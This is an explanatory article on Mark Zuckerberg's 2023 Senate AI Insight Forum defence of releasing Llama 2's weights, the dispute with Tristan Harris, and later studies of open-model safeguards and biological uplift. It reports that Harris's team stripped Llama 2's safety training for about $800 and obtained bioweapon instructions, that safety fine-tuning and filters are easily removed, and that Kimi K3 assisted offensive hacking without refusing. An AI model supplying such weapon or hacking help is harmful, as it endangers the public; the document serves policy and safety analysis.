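# Mark Zuckerberg's remarks at the first Senate AI Insight Forum, September 2023

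## The forum and the text of the remarks

On 13 September 2023 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, gave a short opening statement at a closed-door meeting on artificial intelligence in the United States Senate. Two months earlier Meta had released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone who accepted the company's terms could download and run on their own computers. OpenAI and Google kept their best models on their own servers. Zuckerberg defended Meta's decision to release its models this way and said when the company might change its mind. The best record of his argument is *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), which Meta published "as prepared for delivery". He may have said something different aloud, and no transcript of the meeting is known.

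### A forum in place of a hearing

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, convened the meeting with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich. It was the first of nine AI Insight Forums, which ran until December. In their May 2024 policy roadmap, the four senators, writing as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, explained that AI did not fall neatly under any single Senate committee. Schumer also thought a hearing was the wrong format. Senators' questions drive a hearing, and he wanted experts to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", VentureBeat reported. The committees would write the bills afterwards. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he warned that Congress would be too late if it waited until AI had taken hold in society.

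Press reports put the number of guests at 22. The Working Group's official list has 31 names, but nine organisations appear on it twice, which suggests that nine guests brought a colleague (Zuckerberg's was Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs). The best-known guests came from the industry: Elon Musk of Tesla and X, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Bill Gates. Schumer also invited union and civil rights leaders, including Elizabeth Shuler of the AFL-CIO and Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Clément Delangue came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. Tristan Harris, who challenged Zuckerberg over Llama 2 during the discussion, came from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the big platforms. Deborah Raji of the University of California,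 Berkeley, was the only academic.

Schumer called this a very balanced group. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) counts around 60 percent of the guests as public figures from high-profile technology companies. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, estimated the attendees' combined net worth at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the wider public.

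The hosts invited all 100 senators. Schumer said afterwards that more than 60 came, while FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer’s first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators* gives more than 65. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choosing, and Schumer and Rounds then led a group discussion, according to the Associated Press report *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). In the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation* (2023), Senator John Hickenlooper instead described several rounds, with three minutes for each guest. The difference matters somewhat for how far to trust the published text, which runs to more than 700 words. At an ordinary speaking pace that would take nearer five minutes than three, so Zuckerberg probably either overran or cut something.

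The forum was closed to reporters and the public, and the senators in the audience could not ask questions. Fortune (2023) reported that Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, complained to reporters about both rules. Schumer replied that senators needed to hear from experts in a highly technical field, and compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor manufacturing. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He had already sent Zuckerberg written questions of his own.

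### The leak, the letter and Llama 2

Those questions concerned Llama 2's predecessor, and the answers depend on what a company gives away when it releases a model. A trained language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers, and customers send in requests and get answers back. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or change the model at any time. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can't control the copy after that. Its new owner can run it privately and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change its behavior.

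Meta's first LLaMA, announced in February 2023, was meant to fall between the two. Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week after the announcement, on 3 March, somebody posted a torrent of the model, a file for downloading it from other users' machines, on the web forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

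On 6 June Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Zuckerberg about LLaMA. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) is more even-handed than its reputation as an attack on open models. They accepted that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that they could not study in a closed one, and that open models might keep a few incumbents from dominating the field. But they argued that developers could update and control a closed model when abuse appeared, while nobody could do that for LLaMA once it was circulating freely. They also thought Meta had done little to make the model refuse dangerous requests. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a person's son who needs money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA wrote it.

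The senators set out nine numbered questions and asked for answers by 15 June. They wanted to know:

- what risk assessment Meta had made before the release, how it had vetted the researchers, and what it had done to stop the weights from spreading;
- what it had done since the leak to limit the damage and to track misuse;
- what it had done in training to prevent abuse, and whether the leak had changed its policies;
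- whether it had considered safer ways to give researchers access, such as letting them use the model on Meta's servers;
- whether it had any policy for when a model should *not* be available to the public, for example because of its size or its skill at particular tasks;
- how it weighed risks before a release in general, and whether it would publish that documentation;
- whether it had trained LLaMA on its users' data, and when it used such data for AI research.

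On 18 July, Meta (2023) announced its next release, Llama 2, which was more open than the first LLaMA. It was free for research and commercial use, and Microsoft was the preferred partner. The download included the weights of the basic model and of versions fine-tuned for conversation. Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA. It also argued that openness was safer because many developers could stress-test the models and fix problems together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had taken the opposite view that March. *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) quotes his prediction that within a few years everyone would see open-sourcing AI as "just not wise".

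Three days after the release, Meta was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. One commitment was to release model weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks. The journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Meta how that fitted with its openness, and a spokesperson repeated that an open community could keep finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Kahn (2023) was unpersuaded, and wrote in *There may be less to Meta’s White House A.I. pledge* that anyone who has the weights can adjust them to remove Meta's guardrails.

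### The dispute over the words "open source"

Zuckerberg called Llama 2 open source, as did most of the press. The term has a settled meaning in software. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, maintains a definition that bars licences from discriminating against persons or groups (point 5) or fields of endeavour (point 6).

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* restricts who may use the model and for what purposes. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release had to request a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. This clause applied to only a handful of very large firms; Fortune (2023) named Snapchat, with 750 million users, as one. No licensee may use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. An acceptable use policy also prohibits a long list of uses, many of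 which are already crimes, such as fraud, terrorism and writing malware, while others are lawful, such as military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure.

The Open Source Initiative objected to the name "open source" in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, because Meta was offering "resources available to some users under some conditions". It welcomed the wider access and did not question Meta's wish to hold back competitors. It also opposed limits on use because nobody can know beforehand what a technology will turn out to be good for. It later made the same objection to the Llama 3 licences in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*.

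The initiative is plainly right about the definition, and "open-weight" is the more accurate term. The dispute matters less for safety than one might expect, because the restrictions are legal. Meta can terminate the licence of someone who breaks the rules, but it cannot disable their copy of the model.

### What Zuckerberg had prepared to say

Zuckerberg opened with American leadership in AI. He said that organisations in the room were driving much of the recent progress, which few people in 2023 would have contested, and that he expected this leadership to bring the country some lasting benefit. He agreed that Congress should "engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards", and said that balancing the interests at stake was ultimately the government's job. He also reminded the senators that AI included computer vision and robotics as well as chatbots.

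He then named two "defining issues", safety and access. On safety, he said companies have a duty to build and deploy products responsibly, which is a value judgement, and then gave a factual list of what Meta did about it. Meta worked with academics, published research, issued model cards (short documents describing a model and its limits) and prohibited certain uses. For Llama 2, it had also done red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can fix the faults, and had written a responsible use guide for developers. It was also taking part in an effort by the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society body, to identify and watermark AI-made content.

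Meta's July announcement describes the red-teaming, the guide and the use policy, so the list has some substance. Red-teaming can change the model, but the effect of a guide or a use policy depends on readers' willingness to follow it.

The other issue was access. Zuckerberg predicted that access to the most advanced AI would matter more and more to the prospects of people, companies and whole economies. This led him to Llama 2 and Meta's approach to open source. He said "we're not zealots about this", adding that Meta did not open source everything and that closed models were good too. But he thought openness created more value "in many cases" and was the responsible approach given "where the technology is now". Both qualifications leave Meta room to close a later model without contradicting his remarks.

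Four considerations follow, and they are the core of the defence.

Zuckerberg wanted the United States to keep leading and to define the technical standard that the world uses. That is a value judgement, and one likely to please the audience. He supported it with the factual claim that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi, and added that other countries were working on their own. He left unstated the prediction that, if American companies held back, the world would build on someone else's model. He also assumed that American companies and their government could "shape these models on important issues", but did not explain how they would shape a model after other people had downloaded it.

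Zuckerberg said Meta could build safeguards into its systems by choosing the training data, red-teaming inside and outside the company, fine-tuning, and working with cloud providers that add their own filters. He claimed only that these filters would cover the systems that "most people will actually use". That prediction about ordinary users may well be right, but a cloud provider's filters don't affect someone who runs the weights at home, and the senators' letter had been about such people.

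Zuckerberg described the better safety and security of open source software as "generally accepted", and explained it by the number of outsiders who look for faults and share the repairs. This supports Meta's case only if it also holds for language models, which he assumed without argument. One reason to doubt this is that a programmer who finds a bug in open software can usually point to the faulty lines and correct them, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way.

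Zuckerberg said that open release "democratizes access", levels the playing field and fosters innovation. It is a fact that people can get the model, within the limits of the licence. His claim that competition and innovation will follow is a prediction. The view that this result is worth having is a value judgement, though hardly anybody in the room would have disputed it.

Zuckerberg ended by promising that Meta would "reconsider this approach" if AI systems ever came close to superintelligence (usually meaning AI far more capable than people), because the balance of interests would then shift. He did not say how to tell whether a system was superintelligent or close to it. He also promised only that Meta would reconsider releasing weights, not that it would stop, so it would be hard to show that Meta had broken the promise.

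The remarks omit several things that a senator might have wanted. Zuckerberg endorsed no particular law, although Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed licences for high-risk AI systems. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reports that Microsoft favoured licensing and IBM opposed it. Zuckerberg did not mention the leak. He named no capability short of superintelligence that would lead Meta to withhold a model, though the senators had asked about this in June. All the safeguards he listed apply to the model as Meta releases it or to the services built around it, and he did not say how effective they would be after someone else fine-tuned the weights.

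## What people in the room reported

Tristan Harris told the forum that his team at the Center for Humane Technology had spent $800 and a few hours stripping the safety controls from Llama 2, and that the model had then responded to prompts with instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet. The Washington Post reported this version within days, in an article the Press Herald reprinted, but other outlets later gave different accounts.

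### Three accounts of one exchange

Harris certainly challenged Zuckerberg over the model. Five days after the forum, he and his co-founder Aza Raskin, who was also a guest, discussed on their own podcast what it had felt like to criticise Meta's model in front of him, according to the description of Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023). The details of the exchange are less certain. Business Insider published a longer account the week after the forum, based on two senators who were present and a third person familiar with the meeting. Politico returned to the story in March 2024, and Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees* summarises that version. Benzinga discloses that it wrote the summary partly with its own software.

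| | Washington Post | Business Insider | Politico, as summarised by Benzinga |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Harris's team did | Stripped the safety controls for $800 in a few hours | Took the model for a "test drive" and prompted it | No details |
| What they obtained | Instructions for an unnamed biological weapon | A detailed guide to making anthrax | Information about bioweapons |
| Zuckerberg's reply | Anyone can find it on the internet | Anyone can find it on YouTube | He found it with a Google search |
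| Reaction in the room | No details | Brief surprise, then the next speaker | Laughter |
| Unnamed sources | Two people familiar with the meeting | Two senators present and one other person | At least one official |

If the team only prompted the model, Meta's safety training had failed on the model as released, and Meta could try to do better next time. But if the team altered the model to remove that training, more careful training by Meta might not have helped.

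The Post is probably right on this point. Typing a few questions into a free model does not cost $800. The sum sounds more like the price of computing time for fine-tuning, although the Post did not report what the money paid for. The Post also had some contact with Harris, who gave it a statement but did not respond to Business Insider. The two versions are compatible, because the team would still have had to prompt the model after stripping its controls, and a senator who remembered the anthrax could easily have forgotten the fine-tuning.

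Business Insider has the better sources for Zuckerberg's reply. Both senators who described it were in the room, while the Post's two sources were "familiar with the meeting" and may not have attended. The Post may have paraphrased more loosely, since YouTube is part of the internet.

The Google search is harder to reconcile with the other accounts. If Zuckerberg had found the information online on the spot, rather than just saying that people could, the two senators who described his reply a week later would probably have mentioned it. The story may have become exaggerated in the six months before Politico published it, or in Benzinga's summary.

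The accounts of the mood also differ. Benzinga reported that the audience burst out laughing, and quoted an anonymous official as saying "it wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be". Business Insider called the exchange testy and cited an unnamed senator who said it was among the only moments that had caught people's attention, in a meeting where nearly every guest made the same point about innovation with safeguards. Both descriptions could be accurate, since people laugh during tense exchanges. But because both sources are anonymous, a reader cannot tell whether the official sympathised with Meta or the senator with Harris, and their accounts don't establish who came off better.

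The sources agree only that Harris said Llama 2 had supplied information about a biological weapon, and that Zuckerberg answered that people could get it elsewhere. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the Post's two people might be among Business Insider's three. Meta declined to comment to either publication.

None of this shows that the instructions would have worked. The reporters did not describe seeing the output, and the senators and chief executives in the room could not check it. Two people familiar with Meta told Business Insider that any language model above a certain size could be expected to produce such output unless its developer deliberately restricted it. That makes Harris's story more believable, but a model can produce instructions that sound confident and are wrong.

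Business Insider also reported that Harris answered the YouTube remark by saying that such guides do not come up on YouTube, and that even if they did, Llama 2 offered a level of detail and guidance that they could not. Experiments could address how much a model adds to what a determined person can already find, but the two men did not take the question further. All three of Business Insider's sources said that the claim about anthrax prompted no extended questioning.

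When Harris said he had removed the safeguards from Meta's model, Zuckerberg apparently did not dispute it, but argued that the removal made little difference. That reply is hard to reconcile with his prepared claim that Meta could build safeguards into its models. The argument is reasonable for information that is easy to find, but it would fail for a model that could supply something people couldn't get elsewhere.

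### Other guests on open models

Zuckerberg seems to have delivered the main theme of his text. Attendees told Jalonick and O'Brien that he raised the question of closed and open source models during the discussion. *In Show of Force, Silicon Valley Titans Pledge ‘Getting This Right’*, a New York Times article reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star, also says he highlighted open source research.

According to Government Technology's *Tech Leaders Talk AI During Closed U.S. Senate Meeting*, people in the room told Bloomberg that Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates disagreed about the risks of open source AI. Bloomberg did not report Gates's view, so it is unclear whether he opposed open release.

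Altman told reporters that some things were "totally fine open source and great", but that in future there might be others that "we may not want to" release, and people would have to evaluate the models as they went. Zuckerberg also accepted some open releases and left room to refuse others, but the two differed over what would justify a refusal. Zuckerberg had named superintelligence, whereas evaluating each new model, as Altman suggested, could reveal a reason to withhold one much sooner.

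Harris told the Post that by releasing Llama 2, Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe'". His complaint does not depend on whether his team's instructions were any good. Zuckerberg had told the senators that balancing the interests at stake was ultimately the government's job, but Meta had already made that decision for Llama 2 when it released the model in July.

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, was an ally of Zuckerberg's on policy. In a statement published by Government Technology, he called a licensing regime "a serious blow to open innovation" that would burden smaller companies and open source developers and entrench a few large companies. His argument matters for Llama 2 because licensing is one of the few tools that could block a model before its release.

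Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, were both on the guest list, but the Associated Press, Bloomberg and Post reports quote neither. Delangue defended open source AI in POLITICO Tech's *The Hugging Face case for open AI* (2023), a podcast released eight days after the forum. He argued that it is safe and is needed to keep big technology companies from gaining more market power. He had also told the House Science Committee that open science and open source AI were "extremely aligned" with American values and interests, according to VentureBeat's *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned*. Zuckerberg used both arguments, although Meta is one of the big companies that worried Delangue.

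Later that autumn, Deborah Raji signed a letter from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, where she was a fellow. Miller reports that the letter called the idea that tight control of AI models is the only way to prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". More than 1,700 other people signed, including employees of Meta and Hugging Face. Mozilla's Mark Surman accepted that AI might pose security risks in future but told Miller that linking them to open source was a red herring.

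Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, observed that the executives' recommendations largely followed their companies' interests. This doesn't make any of the recommendations wrong, but a count of opinions in the room is weak evidence about whether open release is safe.

### What the senators said

Few senators responded to Zuckerberg's argument on the record. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican and one of the four hosts, came closest. On CNBC the next morning, he said that the country needed both open source and proprietary models, and that open systems democratise AI, which he wanted. He also wanted the United States to lead "so that our values are embedded in this technology" rather than those of the Chinese Communist Party.

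Both points closely match Zuckerberg's prepared text. However, the excerpts in Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young Joins CNBC’s Squawk Box to Discuss AI Insight Forum* (2023) mention neither Zuckerberg nor Harris, and Young may have held these opinions before the forum. To address the dangers, Zuckerberg had relied on safeguards in the models and the services around them, while Young wanted American companies to stay far enough ahead to counter the bad effects of each new wave of AI. Young thought regulation should focus on particular uses, which most of the executives had also requested, according to Government Technology. This approach would have left the decision to release a model largely with its developer.

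The two unnamed senators in Business Insider described how the exchange with Harris affected the room, but did not say which man they believed.

Chuck Schumer did not mention open models when he spoke to reporters. His main news, in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*, was that "every single person" raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. Bloomberg's sources said nearly every hand went up. Schumer argued that voluntary commitments were not enough because "rogue companies" would ignore them and drag the others down. Meta had signed the White House commitments in July, so he was not obviously talking about Zuckerberg.

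Other senators gave their verdicts on the meeting as a whole:

- Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, called it a "thoughtful conversation" and said that everybody on the panel believed government had a regulatory role, according to Michigan Public (2023).
- Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told reporters she had expected "a nothingburger" and had learned a lot, Miller reports.
- John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, heard little about actual regulation. He told The Washington Times (2023) that the Senate was not close to agreeing on an overarching framework.
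- Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, came away wanting a new independent agency for AI and social media. Big Tech had "written its own rules for too long", he said in a statement that appears in News From The States' *U.S. Senate to examine AI’s wide-ranging impact, Schumer and Rounds say*.

Bennet's complaint plainly covers Meta, but he didn't say whether his agency should have any power over the release of weights. The show of hands didn't settle that either, because Zuckerberg could raise his hand for a government role in regulating AI without conceding anything about Llama 2.

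### The quarrel over the closed doors

Josh Hawley boycotted the forum to protest the companies' influence, and the main press reports that week include no public comment from him on what Zuckerberg said there. He called the event "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age", according to Confino, and objected that companies that had built AI should not help write its rules. The day before, he and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a licensing proposal under which an oversight body could first audit certain AI systems for harms.

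Elizabeth Warren attended the forum and disliked it. She had said beforehand that the best way to hear from technology billionaires was a public hearing, where people could push back. Afterwards she told reporters, "The people of Massachusetts did not send me here not to ask questions." She was complaining about the morning session, which Schumer moderated. The Post reported that Mike Rounds took over the questioning after an hour's break, so the guests did face some questions from a senator.

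Schumer defended the format on the grounds that senators needed expert help. Rounds argued for privacy, telling Bloomberg that he wanted to hear many opinions in a short time and wanted guests to be frank, "not necessarily grandstanding in front of a camera". The next day both men said they would hold more such meetings and that at least some would probably be open to the press. Miller still described the series as private when it ended in December, although Schumer's office published guests' written statements, for example in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.

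Rounds could fairly say that Harris and Zuckerberg argued openly about a bioweapon, which they might have avoided in front of cameras. But their exchange supports Warren's position more strongly. In a public hearing, a senator could have asked Harris whether his team had changed the model and who had checked the output, and asked Zuckerberg what sort of information would change his mind. The answers would have gone into a transcript. Instead, the public got three versions of the conversation from anonymous sources.

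### What the Senate did about open models

The senators returned to open source models, among other topics, at the second forum on 24 October 2023. Miller describes the issue as balancing national security concerns against an opportunity for American innovation. The guests included Stella Biderman, who ran EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds and publishes open models, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The meeting lasted three hours, half as long as the first, and attracted much less attention. Open models came up again on 29 November, in a forum on transparency and copyright.

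Schumer did not give an opinion until the eighth forum, on 6 December, when he said that competition in the open source community "could be a powerful tool" for improving safety and security controls (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*). He added that the leading developers would have to take a more modular approach. This supported Zuckerberg's claim about open source and safety more than anything Schumer had said in September, but Schumer was expressing a hope about what the open source community might do, whereas Zuckerberg had presented the benefit as generally accepted.

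The four hosts published their policy roadmap in May 2024, with one recommendation specifically about open models. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group encouraged committees to investigate the policy implications of different ways of releasing AI systems, particularly the differences between "closed versus fully open-source models" and the options in between. Including those options is sensible, since Llama 2, with its downloadable weights and restrictive licence, falls somewhere in the middle. But after nine forums, the senators recommended further study and endorsed neither Zuckerberg's position nor Harris's. They did give a figure for research funding, at least $32 billion a year, which one guest had already mentioned at the first forum.

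Several of the other recommendations could affect open models more than the one that mentions them. The group asked committees to decide when the government should require testing before a model is deployed. It also wanted a framework for deciding whether and when to place export controls on powerful AI systems, and another for deciding when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. A company probably could not release a classified model for anyone to download. The senators did not make this connection in the roadmap, but their proposals come closer than Zuckerberg's promise to specifying when a developer should keep its weights private.

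The senators also proposed no rule for dividing responsibility when AI causes harm. The roadmap encourages committees to consider whether the law needs clearer standards for holding developers, deployers or users accountable. For an open-weight model, these may be three separate parties. If someone outside Meta removes the controls from a copy of Llama 2 and somebody else misuses it, Meta, the person who removed the controls and the user could each blame one of the others.

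The roadmap was non-binding advice to committees. Around the time of the second forum, the same four senators had introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act. By Miller's description, it would have set up a programme to reward people who find bugs and required reports on data sharing, financial regulation and military AI. None of these measures would have decided whether a company could release a model's weights, and no federal law on that question appears to have come out of the forums. In August 2026, after a Chinese company had released a frontier-level model with open weights, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) still described an "urgent policy battle" over issues including who should get access to the best models.

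## What technical studies show about the safety claims

Zuckerberg told the senators that Meta could make its models safer through red-teaming, fine-tuning, cloud providers' filters and its choice of training data. All four can reduce harm, but they don't all remain equally effective after someone downloads a model. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of what the company did. It describes both the basic models, which had only learned to continue a text, and Llama 2-Chat, the versions that Meta fine-tuned for conversation.

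### Red-teaming, fine-tuning and filters

More than 350 people red-teamed Llama 2, including Meta employees, contractors and outside vendors, with specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Meta used their dialogues for further training and measured progress by how many prompts per hour an average tester found that drew an answer violating safety guidelines. For the smallest model, this figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so a tester still succeeded about once every two hours. The testing covered only answers in English. Meta postponed the release of one mid-sized model because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently.

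The company also tested whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues wrote that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated", but gave no numbers, so readers cannot compare the findings with what Tristan Harris told the forum.

Red-teaming finds faults but does not fix them. Whether a fix lasts depends on how the developer made it, and Meta used fine-tuning. Annotators first wrote good answers to dangerous requests for the model to imitate. They then compared several answers to the same prompt and picked the safest, and Meta used their choices to train a scoring model that rewarded Llama 2-Chat for safe behaviour. Meta also put a reminder to be safe before some prompts, then trained the model to answer the same way without it.

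Meta's safeguards for Llama 2 worked well by its own measures. On a standard test, the largest base model produced toxic text 24.6 percent of the time, and its chat version did so 0.01 percent of the time. Human raters judged answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts and found that Llama 2-Chat broke the rules about as often as ChatGPT or less often. Touvron and colleagues warned that the raters' content standards probably favoured Meta's model. Even allowing for that, Zuckerberg had good grounds for saying that Meta could build safeguards into a model before releasing it.

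Researchers have found that safety fine-tuning on open-weight models is cheap to undo, according to the literature review in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). This makes Harris's account of what his team did to Llama 2 more believable. Meta had also released the base models, which had no safety fine-tuning. Touvron and colleagues told developers to deploy these only after "significant safety tuning". Careful companies would probably follow that instruction, but it would not stop criminals from using the models untuned.

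A cloud provider's filter is a separate program that checks requests to the model and the answers it returns. The provider can improve the filter at any time, and it covers everyone who uses the model through that provider. But the filter is not part of the model's weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such tools valuable and think developers should want to offer them with open models. They also note that anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off.

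### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Choosing what data to train on is the safeguard most likely to keep working after a model is downloaded, because users can't extract information the model never learned. Meta made little use of this safeguard for Llama 2. It excluded its users' data and certain sites known to contain a lot of personal information, but did no further filtering.

Touvron and colleagues gave three reasons for not filtering Llama 2's training data more heavily. A model that has read hateful text is more useful for detecting it, aggressive filtering can accidentally remove some demographic groups from the data, and models trained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer examples during safety fine-tuning. These are reasonable arguments about offensive language, but they hardly justify keeping material that could help someone build a weapon. Zuckerberg had said only that Meta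 was "able to" make its systems safer by selecting the data. That was true, but a senator could easily have understood him to mean that Meta had removed dangerous material from Llama 2.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, later tested how much such removal could achieve. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, whose head, Stella Biderman, had been a guest at the second forum, and from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (about the size of the smallest Llama 2). They trained one on unfiltered text and, for the others, first removed documents on biology that people could use for harm as well as for good. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in some versions a small classifier then decided which of these to remove. The strictest filter removed 8.42 percent of the documents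 in the main stage of training. Two-step filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model.

The filtered models knew much less about the sensitive topics, as measured by harmless questions related to biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to train the missing knowledge back in, the filtered models resisted substantially for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Safeguards that developers had added after training had typically failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

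That is a large improvement, but the models were small, and the researchers had not tried to make them competitive. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. This weakness matters more in 2026 than it would have in 2023 because models now routinely search the web.

Casper and colleagues concluded that filtering works fairly well when a developer removes a whole field of science, but poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. They also cite a study in which filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Information about hacking is especially awkward to filter, because people who defend computer systems need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

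The Chinese company Moonshot nonetheless removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger open-weight model that it announced in October 2026, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material.

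The model's failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. But its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 percent, so the cuts erased about a sixth of the new model's gain. K3's other safeguards had not helped much either. The Decoder reported that K3 assisted with offensive hacking without refusing when the British and American governments' AI security institutes tested it.

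Moonshot aimed to keep K3.1 Pro from extending what freely available models could do, not to make it harmless. It met that aim, since a rival open model from DeepSeek had already scored 85.7 percent on the same test.

### Testing the reply that the information is already online

Moonshot was applying the concept of marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as how much a release increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. Zuckerberg also argued from marginal risk when he told Harris that people could find the same information elsewhere. This argument depends on how much the model adds to those other sources, however alarming its output looks. Researchers can test it by giving some people a language model and the internet, giving others only the internet, and comparing how well they do.

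The research organisation RAND published an early test four months after the forum, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Fifteen teams of three played attackers and planned biological attacks. All could use the internet, and some also had one of two unnamed chatbots. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to the plans, and RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

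Walsh (2024) thought the announcement overstated the results, since the teams had only written plans. He was right to be cautious, and 15 teams are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. Still, the result gave Zuckerberg's argument some support when Llama 2 was fairly new.

Results for later models are less reassuring. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects results from such studies ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It lists no significant benefit from using Claude 3 in Anthropic's 2024 trial with 30 experts, but a score 2.53 times as high in a trial of the later Claude Opus 4.

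Two larger studies published in February 2026 seem at first to contradict each other. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology a set of written and computer-based problems. People with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The group with language models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The language models often did better alone than with a novice's help.

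The study was not fully randomised. Ten participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order, and the others worked under only one. Everyone also knew whether they had a model, which may have affected their effort. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of an effect this large.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices had eight weeks to complete a series of practical tasks in a real laboratory without human guidance. Four of the 77 people with language models finished the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

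Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. The group with language models got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which slightly supports Zuckerberg's argument if he did mention YouTube to Harris.

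The two studies are compatible, because answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing estimates from written tests with estimates from laboratories. The laboratory trial is more relevant to a claim about weapons. However, GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

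The laboratory result may also already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Many people had instead taken the result to show that practical skill was the main obstacle and that no chatbot could supply it. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with language models as having made the right choice at a desk-based step. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might well find a larger benefit.

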